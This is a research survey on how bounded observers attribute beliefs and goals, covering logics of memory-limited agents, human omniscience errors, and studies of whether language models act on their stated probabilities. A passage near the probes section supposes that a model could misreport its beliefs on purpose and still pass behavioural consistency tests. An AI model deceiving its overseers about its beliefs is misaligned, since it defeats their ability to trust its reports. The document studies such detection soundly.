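*Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009) gives the observer the same limits as the agents it observes. The chapter, in Meyer and Broersen's *Knowledge Representation for Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, extends a step-by-step logic that Alechina and colleagues had used for agents with small memories, in which new formulas overwrite old ones. The extension lets the agents reason about each other. If A believes that B believes two formulas, and a third follows from them by a rule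 that A assumes B uses, A may conclude that B will believe the third at the next step. A can also reason about what B believes that C believes, up to a fixed depth. Each of these attributions takes up a place in A's memory, just like A's other beliefs.

An agent in this model can record that it believes something, but not that it lacks a belief. If it searched its memory for a statement c, didn't find it, and recorded "I don't believe c", it might then derive c and contradict itself, even though its premises were consistent.

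### Same beliefs, different order

Alechina, Logan and colleagues found that agents reasoning this way can attribute beliefs incorrectly. The invented example below shows how this can happen even when the observer knows all of the other agent's premises and rules. It uses modus ponens, but the argument doesn't depend on which rule is used.

Suppose the booking program keeps three of its earlier beliefs in permanent storage as premises: p (the 9:15 is full), p → q (so take the 8:40) and p → t (so the 9:45 will be crowded). Its working memory holds three formulas. It works out q, overwrites it with t, and keeps alternating between the two. A second program has the same premises, rules and amount of memory, but works out t first. It observes the booking program and assumes that the booking program reasons in the same order as it does.

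| Step | What the booking program holds | What the observer thinks it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p |
| 2 | p, p → q | p, p → t |
| 3 | p, p → q, q | p, p → t, t |
| 4 | p, p → t, q | p, p → q, t |
| 5 | p, p → t, t | p, p → q, q |
| 6 | p, p → q, t | p, p → t, q |
| 7 | as at step 3 | as at step 3 |

From step 3 onwards, the observer is always wrong about which conclusion the booking program has in mind. At step 4 it expects a warning about the 9:45, but the program is ready to recommend the 8:40. Waiting doesn't help, because both columns repeat every four steps.

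With unlimited memory, the mistake would correct itself. Both columns would contain all five formulas by step 5, and the order in which they arrived would no longer matter. Overwriting is what makes the order matter permanently. In general, when agents have bounded memory and computation, nothing guarantees that their attributions to each other will be correct, even in the limit. (An observer is correct in the limit if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before.)

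The observer could also copy a formula from the booking program and so learn that the program held that formula at that moment. But the model limits the number of copies, and in this example the information is out of date within two steps.

### Attributing a strategy

As a remedy, Alechina, Logan and colleagues propose adding reasoning strategies to the logic, so that an observer can attribute a way of reasoning as well as beliefs and rules. A strategy can be as simple as an order of preference among formulas. In the example, the observer needs to know what the booking program overwrites and that its strategy is to work out q before t. An observer that knows the other agent's strategy will be correct in the limit.

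The observer may still be wrong at first. Suppose it knows the booking program's four-step cycle but not which step the program has reached. It could ask at two successive steps whether the program currently holds q. The possible answers are yes and yes, yes and no, no and no, or no and yes, and each pair fits only one place in the cycle. The observer can then predict what the program holds at every later step.

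But following the booking program's reasoning formula by formula takes all three places in the observer's own memory and every one of its steps. If the observer is no larger or faster than the booking program, it can't do any reasoning of its own.

The observer could save effort by remembering only that the program holds q for two steps and then t for two steps. *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) used a similar shortcut to check by computer whether a system of agents would meet its requirements. Rakib's analysis and experiments suggested that an ordinary model checker was unlikely to cope with problems of a reasonable size, because the agents had too many possible next steps. He therefore specified the order in which some agents reasoned, and described others only by their outward behaviour over time. An observer could describe a reservation computer by its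 outward behaviour if it needs to know when the computer will reply but not how it finds the answer.

Someone who writes a program with a fixed order of rules knows its strategy. For other agents, the observer has to infer the strategy from behaviour, and short observations can mislead. Two programs that both work out q and then t will look the same until their memories fill up, even if one will then discard its oldest formula and the other its newest.

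### Knowing more than the agent

An observer with more memory than the agent can make a different mistake. If the second program had five places in its memory, it could hold all three premises and both conclusions at once. It might assume that the booking program also believed both conclusions, and expect it to recommend the 8:40 and warn about the 9:45 in the same reply. But the booking program never holds both conclusions at once, so it would have to work one of them out again.

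People make a related mistake when they know a fact that the agent doesn't. Bio and Khemlani (2026), in *Naïve epistemics*, call it an omniscience error. The problems in their experiments describe students searching a school for clues to a password. In one, Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library. Participants must say what follows.

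It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, because nothing suggests that Taylor knows about the globe. Yet many participants answered that Taylor knows the password. In the first five experiments, they built their answers by clicking on words and phrases, so that the researchers didn't have to suggest a complete conclusion. In the last experiment shown here, they typed their answers freely.

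| Experiment | Participants analysed | Main change from the original | Answers with an omniscience error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 54 | none | 44% |
| 1b | 43 | different verbs in the problem and the answer | 50% |
| 1c | 43 | "you discover that" before the last fact | 39% |
| 1d | 45 | problem says the student doesn't know the fact | 27% |
| 1e | 55 | as 1d, with half the questions asking what the student can conclude | 17% |
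| 2 | 55 | typed answers | 13% |

The figures for Experiments 1a to 1c probably overstate how often people make this error. In half of the problems, the student was in the same unlocked room as the globe, so a participant might reasonably have assumed that the student could see it. Bio and Khemlani still counted "Ari knows the password" as an error. In Experiment 1a, the error rate was 54% when the student was in the room with the globe and 33% when the student was elsewhere.

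This explanation is much less plausible for Experiments 1d and 1e, because participants were told explicitly in every problem that the student was in a different room and didn't know about the object. In 1e, participants made the error 13% of the time when asked what they themselves could conclude, and 21% when asked what the student could conclude. The second question should have drawn attention to the student's ignorance, though it also prompted participants to answer about the student.

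The clickable phrases included "knows" and "believes", which may also have encouraged errors. This would help explain why the error rate was so much lower when people typed their own answers. Even then, they made the error in 22% of problems that needed only modus ponens, compared with 5% of those that needed modus tollens. The difference may be because participants who can't draw a conclusion themselves can't attribute it to anyone else.

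Bio and Khemlani attribute the error to the observer's limited working memory. On their theory, people imagine the situation that Taylor knows about and mentally label it "Taylor knows this". When they learn about the globe, they ought to imagine a second situation that combines Taylor's knowledge with the new fact. Many save effort by adding the globe to the situation they have already labelled, and so conclude that Taylor knows about it too. So the error occurs only when the observer knows more than the agent and fails to keep the extra knowledge separate.

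The experiments concern facts the agent lacks, not conclusions it has failed to draw. Taylor needs only one easy inference to get from the globe to the password. An observer might keep track of what Pomerance had seen and still overestimate his arithmetic.

Another experiment tested how people reason about beliefs about beliefs. The 36 participants were told that Amari believes that Riley knows that an animal is a buzzard. Amari could be mistaken, so it doesn't follow that the animal is a buzzard or that Riley knows it is. Yet 81% concluded that it was a buzzard, and 83% that Riley knew it was. When told only that Amari believed that Riley believed the animal was a buzzard, 69% concluded that Amari believed it too. An observer that learns about agents from other observers' reports could easily mistake somebody's guess for a fact.

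Ignoring the difference between what one knows and what another agent knows may still be a sensible way to save effort. In *Factive mindreading*, Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) simulated observers with limited resources that had to predict other agents. The observers often did best by tracking which facts the other agent also knew, without representing the content of its beliefs. Observers using this strategy tended to make mistakes in the same cases as young children and non-human primates. Even observers with more sophisticated strategies avoided representing beliefs unless they had to.

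The strategy takes little extra effort because the observer has already stored the facts and only needs to mark the shared ones. But it fails in a well-known test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. An observer who only marks shared facts can record that Sally doesn't know the marble is in the box. But the observer can't record that she thinks it is in the basket, and so can't predict that she will look there.

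### Predicting the win but not the moves

Suppose the observer is weaker than the agent. A beginner is playing a chess program that has beaten everyone at her club. The program has thirty legal moves, and she wouldn't give any of them more than a one-in-five chance of being played next. If she could reliably predict its moves, she could play equally good ones herself. But she would still put its chance of winning at 99%.

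The observer has attributed to the program a goal and more skill than she has, which lets her predict the result without knowing how the program will achieve it. AI researchers call this Vingean agency, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that anyone could foresee in detail what minds much smarter than ours would do.

An observer with unlimited computing power would not need to attribute a goal to the program, because it could predict the win by calculating every move. The beginner needs the goal because she can't do that calculation. McCarthy gave similar reasons for attributing beliefs to a program even when one already has its code.

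It is less clear that the beginner needs to attribute beliefs to the program. If she thinks it is right about everything she knows, her own beliefs are her best guide to its beliefs about the position. She can guess its next move by asking what she would do to win from there. This is projective attribution, but she knows she is the worse player, so she shouldn't be surprised when the program does something else. Attributing separate beliefs to the program becomes useful once she knows something it doesn't. If a friend tells her that this version misjudges a certain endgame, she can predict that the program will head for that endgame because it believes the endgame is winning.

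One objection is that the observer may know what the program believes without being able to use that knowledge. Suppose the screen shows that the program assesses Black's dark squares as weak, but she doesn't know what follows from this. She might do best to keep a short list of the program's known beliefs, consult it for closely related questions, such as how the program will assess the dark squares, and rely on her own judgement for everything else.

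But she doesn't need a separate list for this. She trusts the program, so she now also believes that the dark squares are weak, even though she can't use the belief. Many people believe that E = mc² in the same way. Her beliefs don't have to be coherent either, because she is a limited reasoner herself.

This answer works less well if she can't interpret the program's moves. She may notice that it pushes a pawn up the edge of the board whenever it is ahead. She would never play that way and has no idea what the pawn is for, but she expects the program to do it again. She can't predict this by asking what she would do to win. She needs to remember how this particular program behaves, as the observer of the booking program did with the pattern of q and t.

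Her predictions are least reliable when the program might have made a mistake. If it gives up its queen for a pawn, the move looks like a blunder to her, but given the program's record, it is probably a deep sacrifice. She may not know which until the game is over. She also can't use Jago's method to estimate how far ahead the program reasons, because she would first have to find the beliefs that made the move sensible.

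## Testing whether language models act on beliefs

The beginner at the chess club could only watch her program play, but an observer of a language model can also question it, putting each question to a fresh copy that has no record of the others. For example, the observer could ask one copy how likely it is that a patient has kidney disease, ask a second whether to test the patient, and offer a third a bet on the diagnosis. If the model has a belief about the patient, the three answers should be consistent. If it doesn't, an answer such as "30%" from the first copy may only be a number that often follows such questions in the model's training text, and it wouldn't help the observer predict the other two answers.

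In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) base a test on interpretationism, without claiming that it is the right theory of belief. For each case, they infer one unobserved number from some of a model's answers and call it the model's latent belief about the case. They then test whether an observer can use this number to predict the rest of the answers.

### Sixteen answers about every case

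Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game between AI models, as one of the innocent players saw it, and judges whether a named player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads the materials of a social-science experiment with two conditions and judges whether the average outcome was higher in the first condition.

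The model gives sixteen separate answers about each case. Three express a probability: as a number between 0 and 1, as one of five ranges, and as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen are yes-or-no decisions. In one, the model decides whether to act, for instance by screening the patient. The remaining twelve cover four choices, each presented in three ways.

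| Act if the probability is at least | Cost of a missed case, compared with a false alarm | Points a bet wins if right (it loses 1 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 |

The three prompts in each row call for the same answer. In the top row, needless screening incurs a loss of 1 and a missed illness a loss of 2. If p is the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, the average loss is 1 − p with screening and 2p without it, so screening is better when p is above one third. The bet gains 2p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive under the same condition. A model that cares only about average results and puts the chance of disease at 25% should therefore say no to all three prompts in the top row and yes to all three in the second.

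The statistical analysis assigns each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt j,

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Because βⱼ is positive, a yes can only become more likely as the belief rises. A large βⱼ describes a model that switches sharply from no to yes, and αⱼ and βⱼ together determine the belief at which it switches. Both stay the same for every case in a domain, so z alone has to account for the differences between one patient and another. The numerical reports scatter around z, which ties its scale to probability.

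Without restrictions like these, any set of answers would pass the test, because the digits of a single number can encode any list of sixteen answers, just as an awareness set can contain any list of sentences. Smolin and Wilder also tried two latent numbers per case, and curves instead of straight lines, but neither improved the predictions.

### Strong and weak models

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases and estimated the α's and β's from the rest. For each case set aside, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

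One measure is how often the prediction correctly orders pairs of cases to which the model responded differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the latent belief accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores broadly rose with the models' general ability, and less capable models did much worse.

A sceptic might say that the sixteen answers agree only because they all respond to the same profile. An elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease invites a yes to any question about kidney disease. But a mere association of this kind wouldn't tell the model to accept a bet at 4 to 1 and refuse it at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder tested this by using the same α and β for all the prompts with a stated threshold, cost or bet, and making the decision depend on how far the belief lies above the threshold τ that the prompt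 implies:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They then fitted this version without one of the three framings or one of the three domains, and predicted the decisions they had left out. For the strongest models, the ordering score stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. An observer could learn how such a model acts on its suspicions in Werewolf and use this to predict its medical decisions. For weaker models, these predictions were much less accurate than when the observer had seen examples of the same kind of decision.

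An observer usually can't ask a model sixteen questions before every prediction, but for the best models one question was nearly enough. The numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary of their beliefs.

These results depend somewhat on which cases Smolin and Wilder kept. They kept a case only if a program could read all sixteen of the model's answers. This hardly affected the strongest models, but it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If unreadable answers are more common where a model is confused, the remaining cases make it look more coherent than it is. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so the results may not hold when a model answers without reasoning first.

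### The same belief with a different threshold

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening and then turns down a bet that wins 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The model may still be acting on its stated belief. Smolin and Wilder's analysis can account for this because it estimates the belief at which the model actually switches from no to yes, which may differ from the threshold in the prompt.

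In the strongest models, the two nearly matched. Framing strongly affected weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to the equivalent decision about thresholds or costs. They were still more likely to say yes as the latent belief rose. Smolin and Wilder conclude that these models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. A weak model might be surer about one patient than another, and act accordingly, without being able to turn its confidence into the right number or apply a numerical rule to it.

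An observer who assumed the model was perfectly rational would take the refused bet as evidence of a weaker belief, and would then mispredict the model's other decisions about the same case. Knowing that this model is reluctant to bet would prevent that error. The reluctance needn't be a mistake, since Smolin and Wilder point out that a risk-averse agent would also turn down some bets with a positive average gain.

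Separating beliefs from thresholds in this way reconciles two other studies of stated confidence that seem to contradict each other. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on paid tasks were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly failed to turn useful confidence estimates into good decisions about when to abstain, and kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties. The 2025 study tested only whether each model's choices would be rational under some attitude to gains and losses. The 2026 study set the penalties and checked whether the models lost points. A model that responds to its confidence but is too willing to answer could pass the first test and fail the second.

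### Stated beliefs that leave something out

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions. Wilder is also an author of this study. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. They asked the model for the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in a separate one asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

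If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the information the model has about the patient that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives two patients each a 30% chance of having a disease but diagnoses only one of them. The diagnosed patient should be no more likely to be ill than the other. If that patient is more likely to be ill, the model had information that the 30% did not reflect. The other condition in Smolin and Wilder's analysis is that choices must move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

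Yamin and colleagues assume that the model considers a given kind of error equally bad whatever the patient's details, without needing to know how bad. Otherwise, a suitable set of preferences could explain any behaviour. They prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its behaviour on the task is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs. A nearly rational agent tends to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best.

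All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but the failures differed greatly in size. Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others. The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one, Llama on fever. In the other six, the data couldn't rule out a range where choices stayed the same as the probability rose.

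This result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. Two copies of a model may reason differently about the same patient and arrive at different probabilities, such as 25% and 40%. Even if each copy acts perfectly on its own belief, the second copy's decision will reflect considerations missing from the first copy's report. Yamin and colleagues would count this as a failure of the report. Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy measurement of the latent belief. When they checked whether decisions carried extra information about the truth beyond the latent belief, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5%. They had inferred the belief from all sixteen answers, including the decision they were checking, which may have made the test easier to pass.

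*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models that don't reason before answering. Each model gave an answer with a confidence rating, then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings tracked commitment more closely than correctness, which makes them more useful to an observer predicting what the model will do with its answer than to a user who wants to know whether the answer is right.

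### Betting against one's own forecast

The most discouraging results come from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model first gave its own probability for an event, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. They instructed the models to bet in line with their beliefs.

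If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market price implies 50%, it should bet on the event. In tests by Pal and colleagues, no model bet in line with its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple artificial cases such as a fair coin. Their choice of side also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution. So the bets followed some stable pattern that the stated beliefs didn't predict.

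The models may have revised their probabilities after seeing the market price, as sensible forecasters often do when others disagree with them. A partial revision wouldn't explain bets on the wrong side, because a forecaster who moves from 70% to 60% should still bet on an event that the market puts at 50%. If she moved all the way to 50%, she would have no reason to bet on either side, and her choice might be arbitrary. The prompt may have encouraged the models to move all the way by stressing that the market was fair. A better test would ask for the model's probability again after it had seen the price.

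Pal and colleagues also examined how models defend their answers when a user says that they are wrong. A consistent model should give up its less confident answers more readily. On a scale from −1 (perfectly reversed) to 1 (perfectly consistent), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. When Pal and colleagues estimated Llama 3.1 8B's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, it scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, meaning that it was more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

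Findings conflict on whether more capable models are more coherent. Smolin and Wilder found that they were, whereas Pal and colleagues found inconsistency in strong models too, and task performance poorly predicted a model's consistency. The studies used different models and tasks. Some of Pal and colleagues' belief measurements also allowed only a one-letter answer, while Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning before the answer. Nobody can tell which difference matters without running the Metaculus bets on the newer models.

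### Acting on a belief and updating it

Smolin and Wilder's main test holds the evidence fixed. A model could act consistently on its beliefs and still update them badly when it learns something new. The standard for updating beliefs is Bayes' theorem. An agent multiplies its prior odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a patient has a 20% chance of diabetes (odds of 1 to 4) and a new test result is three times as likely in diabetics, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

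Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for a diagnosis, revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, which let them calculate what the second answer should have been. The average squared gap between the model's second answer and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. These figures correspond to typical gaps of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

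In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways a model can take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the models' probabilities, which lead to wrong answers even when the calculation is correct. In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the Bayesian calculation usually beat the models' own updates. In both studies, models didn't consistently follow Bayes' theorem, but the results differ on whether following it would help.

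Neither study undermines the claim that strong models act on beliefs. A doctor may treat each patient according to her current opinion and still overreact to every new test. Someone who knows her opinion can predict what she will prescribe today, but would also need to know how she revises her opinion to predict what she will prescribe next week.

### Which entity has the belief?

In "The model believes the patient is ill", "the model" could mean the trained network, which answers thousands of users at once, or what happens in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder's main results are about the network's general tendency, since each of the sixteen answers came from a separate conversation.

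They also tested how much individual conversations differ. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without committing to a number. They then started five new conversations from each piece and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half the variation among answers to the same case was between pieces of reasoning, and the rest was between answers that followed the same piece. Using a similar method, they found that answers given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted decisions made after another to some extent, but predicted decisions made after the same piece better, sometimes much better.

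The beliefs that predict a model's behavior depend partly on the network and partly on the conversation. To predict what a model will do in the middle of a long task, an observer should ask it within that conversation, or within a copy of it, because the same model may reach a different view in a new conversation.

Philosophers have asked the same question for other purposes, such as working out which entities might deserve moral consideration. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses the candidates that David Chalmers set out in 2025. Chalmers is left with the virtual instance, meaning the network as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. He rejects the network itself because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because successive steps of one conversation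 may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

Some services switch between networks during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants the individual to persist through the switch, so he prefers to identify it with a thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin would count two individuals. As a network reads a conversation, it stores internal results for each earlier word and draws on them when it produces the next one. A new network can't use these results, so it has to reread the transcript and build its own, which may differ.

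This matters to an observer even if the question about minds has no answer. Suppose the first network concludes that a user is a beginner but doesn't write this in the transcript. The second network will share this belief only if it draws the same conclusion from the transcript. It is more likely to share a belief that the first network has written down.

Beckmann and Butlin propose another candidate, the persona, a stable character that a network can adopt. This is usually the helpful assistant, but long conversations about a model's inner experience can gradually draw the model into a different character that claims to be conscious. On one version of the view, each stretch of conversation under a single persona is a separate individual, while on another, all stretches under the same persona belong to one individual, even across conversations. Chalmers had considered the first version and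 found that such individuals would be less persistent than virtual instances but more psychologically unified. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the persona views and the virtual instance.

The persona views seem most useful when a model's behaviour changes abruptly. An observer who attributes a single set of beliefs to the whole conversation will keep expecting the assistant's answers after the change. But the new persona can still draw on the earlier conversation, including what the assistant had concluded about the user, so the observer shouldn't discard the earlier attributions altogether.

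### Does the belief need a matching inner state?

Dennett's robot Sally acted like Mary but used a different internal method, and Dennett was willing to attribute Mary's beliefs to Sally. Someone who rejects this will want to find the belief inside a language model. Researchers look for it with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate, for instance, whether the model represents a sentence as true.

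Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards that an inner state should meet before we call it a belief. It should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that different wordings of a claim, and logical combinations of claims, get consistent values. It should work the same way across subjects. And the model should use it in deciding what to do. They consider coherence necessary because without it we couldn't understand the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. But it isn't sufficient, since a probe could give coherent readings by picking up what a character in a story believes rather than what the model itself believes.

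The standard of use requires evidence that the signal a probe finds affects the model's behaviour. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually train a probe on sentences already labelled as true or false. The labels add information from outside the model, so the probe may find a signal that predicts the truth but doesn't affect the model's decisions. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers can change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

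Beckmann and Butlin tested whether a model's inner state affects which persona it adopts. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a character that claims to be conscious, and altered the stored internal results from its earlier replies but not the transcript. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one described itself as a language model every time. The experiment was small, and the signal it changed represents a character rather than a belief about the world. But it shows that the inner state affected the model's answers, which a probe reading alone could not show.

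Some findings also complicate the idea that a network has one set of beliefs behind all its characters. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a network's activity that separates true from false claims, but which claims it marks as true depends on the persona the model has adopted. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's truth signals stay mostly intact when it plays a historical figure. A model playing Charles Darwin may therefore say things in character that it does not represent as true, while a deeper change of persona can alter what it represents as true.

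An observer can make most predictions about a model without finding its inner state, but behaviour is a weaker guide when the model might be misreporting its beliefs on purpose. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass their tests, since a model that gave false probabilities and made decisions to match would look the same as one that believed them. Probes might tell the two apart. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same test of Bayesian updating to the beliefs that models state during games and to those that probes extract from their internal activity. In Smolin and Wilder's scheme, a probe's reading could be added as a seventeenth output. If the latent belief predicted the model's words and decisions but not the reading, the observer would have a reason to suspect that the model was misreporting its beliefs or that the probe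 was inaccurate.

### Accepting the consequences

All the evidence that strong models act on beliefs concerns one claim at a time. A model might have a latent belief of 0.9 that 8051 is prime, and all sixteen of its answers about this might fit that belief. If asked whether 83 divides 8051, the same model might do the division and say yes, and do so consistently across sixteen more answers. Smolin and Wilder's analysis would give the model the highest score for both beliefs, even though they contradict each other. The analysis doesn't test logical closure, which is whether an agent believes what follows from its beliefs.

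*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's training text is full of contradictions, so a model that captured the text properly would have incoherent beliefs. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the model for incoherence, but to predict the model, an observer still needs to know which consequences of its beliefs it accepts.

The closest test is in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which checks whether the probabilities models give to different claims are consistent. Normalization requires the probabilities of all the alternatives to add up to 1. Monotonicity requires a claim to be no more probable than anything that follows from it, so in Elga and Rayo's example, "sunny and windy" can't be more probable than "sunny". Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to get the same probability. Models often broke all three rules when the questions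 came in separate conversations, but the stronger models mostly followed them when the questions came in the same conversation.

Within a conversation, a model can use its earlier answers to keep the next one consistent. This resembles Bjerring and Skipper's test of competence, which an agent can pass even if it only comes to believe a consequence when asked about it. Answers from separate conversations look more like Elga and Rayo's access table, in which the information an agent can use depends on its situation. An observer can therefore expect a strong model to accept an obvious consequence of something it has just said, but shouldn't expect the same model in a new conversation to have taken that consequence into account.

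Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates that half of a group of patients exercise, and that diabetes affects 10% of those who exercise and 20% of those who don't, these estimates imply a rate of 15% for the whole group. Across their tasks, the models' overall estimates usually differed from the ones implied by their other answers. The discrepancies were considerably larger than those of an ordinary statistical program trained on the real data. No model was consistently the best, and some that had done well on the tests of belief and decision did poorly here. So a model may act on a probability that is inconsistent with others it would give.

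Larger models do seem better in this respect. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) takes a stricter approach by building some closure into the definition of belief. It counts a belief as structured only if the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts consistently.

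According to *AGM-Bench*, virtually all ordinary reasoning benchmarks give a model fixed premises and ask it for a conclusion. A good score shows that the model can draw the inference when asked, but not whether it had already done so or would do so unprompted. Tsujimura and colleagues add in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that inconsistency is hard to tell from a lack of skill when a test relies on questions with known answers. An observer of a limited reasoner needs to know about both, because more time may make up for a slow method but not for a habit of contradicting oneself.

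More reasoning should help if the trouble is that models haven't yet drawn the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. The results so far are mixed. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning couldn't reliably calculate even simple posterior probabilities. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. With high reasoning, its stated probabilities left out less of the information that its decisions revealed in three of the four tasks, but the improvement was clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty only for heart disease. In the fourth task, diabetes, the estimate was slightly worse. Reasoning can also make two copies of a model disagree, since Smolin and Wilder found that different lines of reasoning can lead to different beliefs.

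A model's beliefs can also shift without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. An agent that follows Bayes' theorem can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it expected that, it would already have changed its belief. The models' beliefs drifted in the early rounds, although their earlier answers contained no new information about the question.

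To estimate a model's reasoning depth, researchers would have to vary the number of steps between premises and conclusion. They could measure the latent belief in each line of a proof with several prompts, as Smolin and Wilder do, first with immediate answers and then with room to reason. The laws of probability say what to expect at each step:

P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(if p then q) − 1

If a model assigns 95% probability to p and 95% to "if p then q", it should assign at least 90% to q. The doubts add up over a longer chain. With a first premise at 95% and nineteen conditionals at 95% each, the lower limit for the final conclusion is zero, so a model could reject it without violating the laws of probability. Researchers testing long chains would therefore need premises the model is almost certain of, such as the steps in calculating 83 × 97.

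## Inferring goals from behaviour that contains mistakes

Smolin and Wilder could infer a model's beliefs from its decisions because they had told the model in the prompts what to aim for. Often, though, observers can see what an agent knows and does, but not what it is trying to achieve.

The usual method is inverse planning. The observer assumes a planner, which is a procedure that turns an agent's goal into behaviour, mistakes included. For each goal the agent might have, the observer asks how likely this planner would be to produce the acts the agent performed, and then applies Bayes' theorem:

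P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose there are two trains to Leeds, an early one and a cheap one, and the observer wants to know whether the booking program's goal is to arrive early or to save money. The observer thinks saving money is four times as likely, and assumes the program picks the right train for its goal 90% of the time. The program then books the early train. It would do this 90% of the time if its goal were to arrive early and 10% if its goal were to save money, so the probability that its goal is to arrive early rises from 20% to 69%. Booking the early train again raises it to 95%.

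If the observer had assumed that the planner never makes mistakes, one booking of each kind would have ruled out both goals. So the observer has to allow for mistakes, and the goal it infers depends on which mistakes it allows for.

### Four choices out of five

Most researchers allow for mistakes with a noisy-choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

Here U(a) is how well the act a serves the agent's goal, and β is how reliably the agent picks better acts over worse ones. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. The higher β is, the more often it picks the best act. An agent that follows this rule often picks the slightly worse of two options, but seldom picks one that is much worse.

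With two options, A and B, the agent is exp(β(U_A − U_B)) times as likely to pick A as B. Suppose it picks A four times out of five. The ratio that fits best is 4 to 1, so

β(U_A − U_B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

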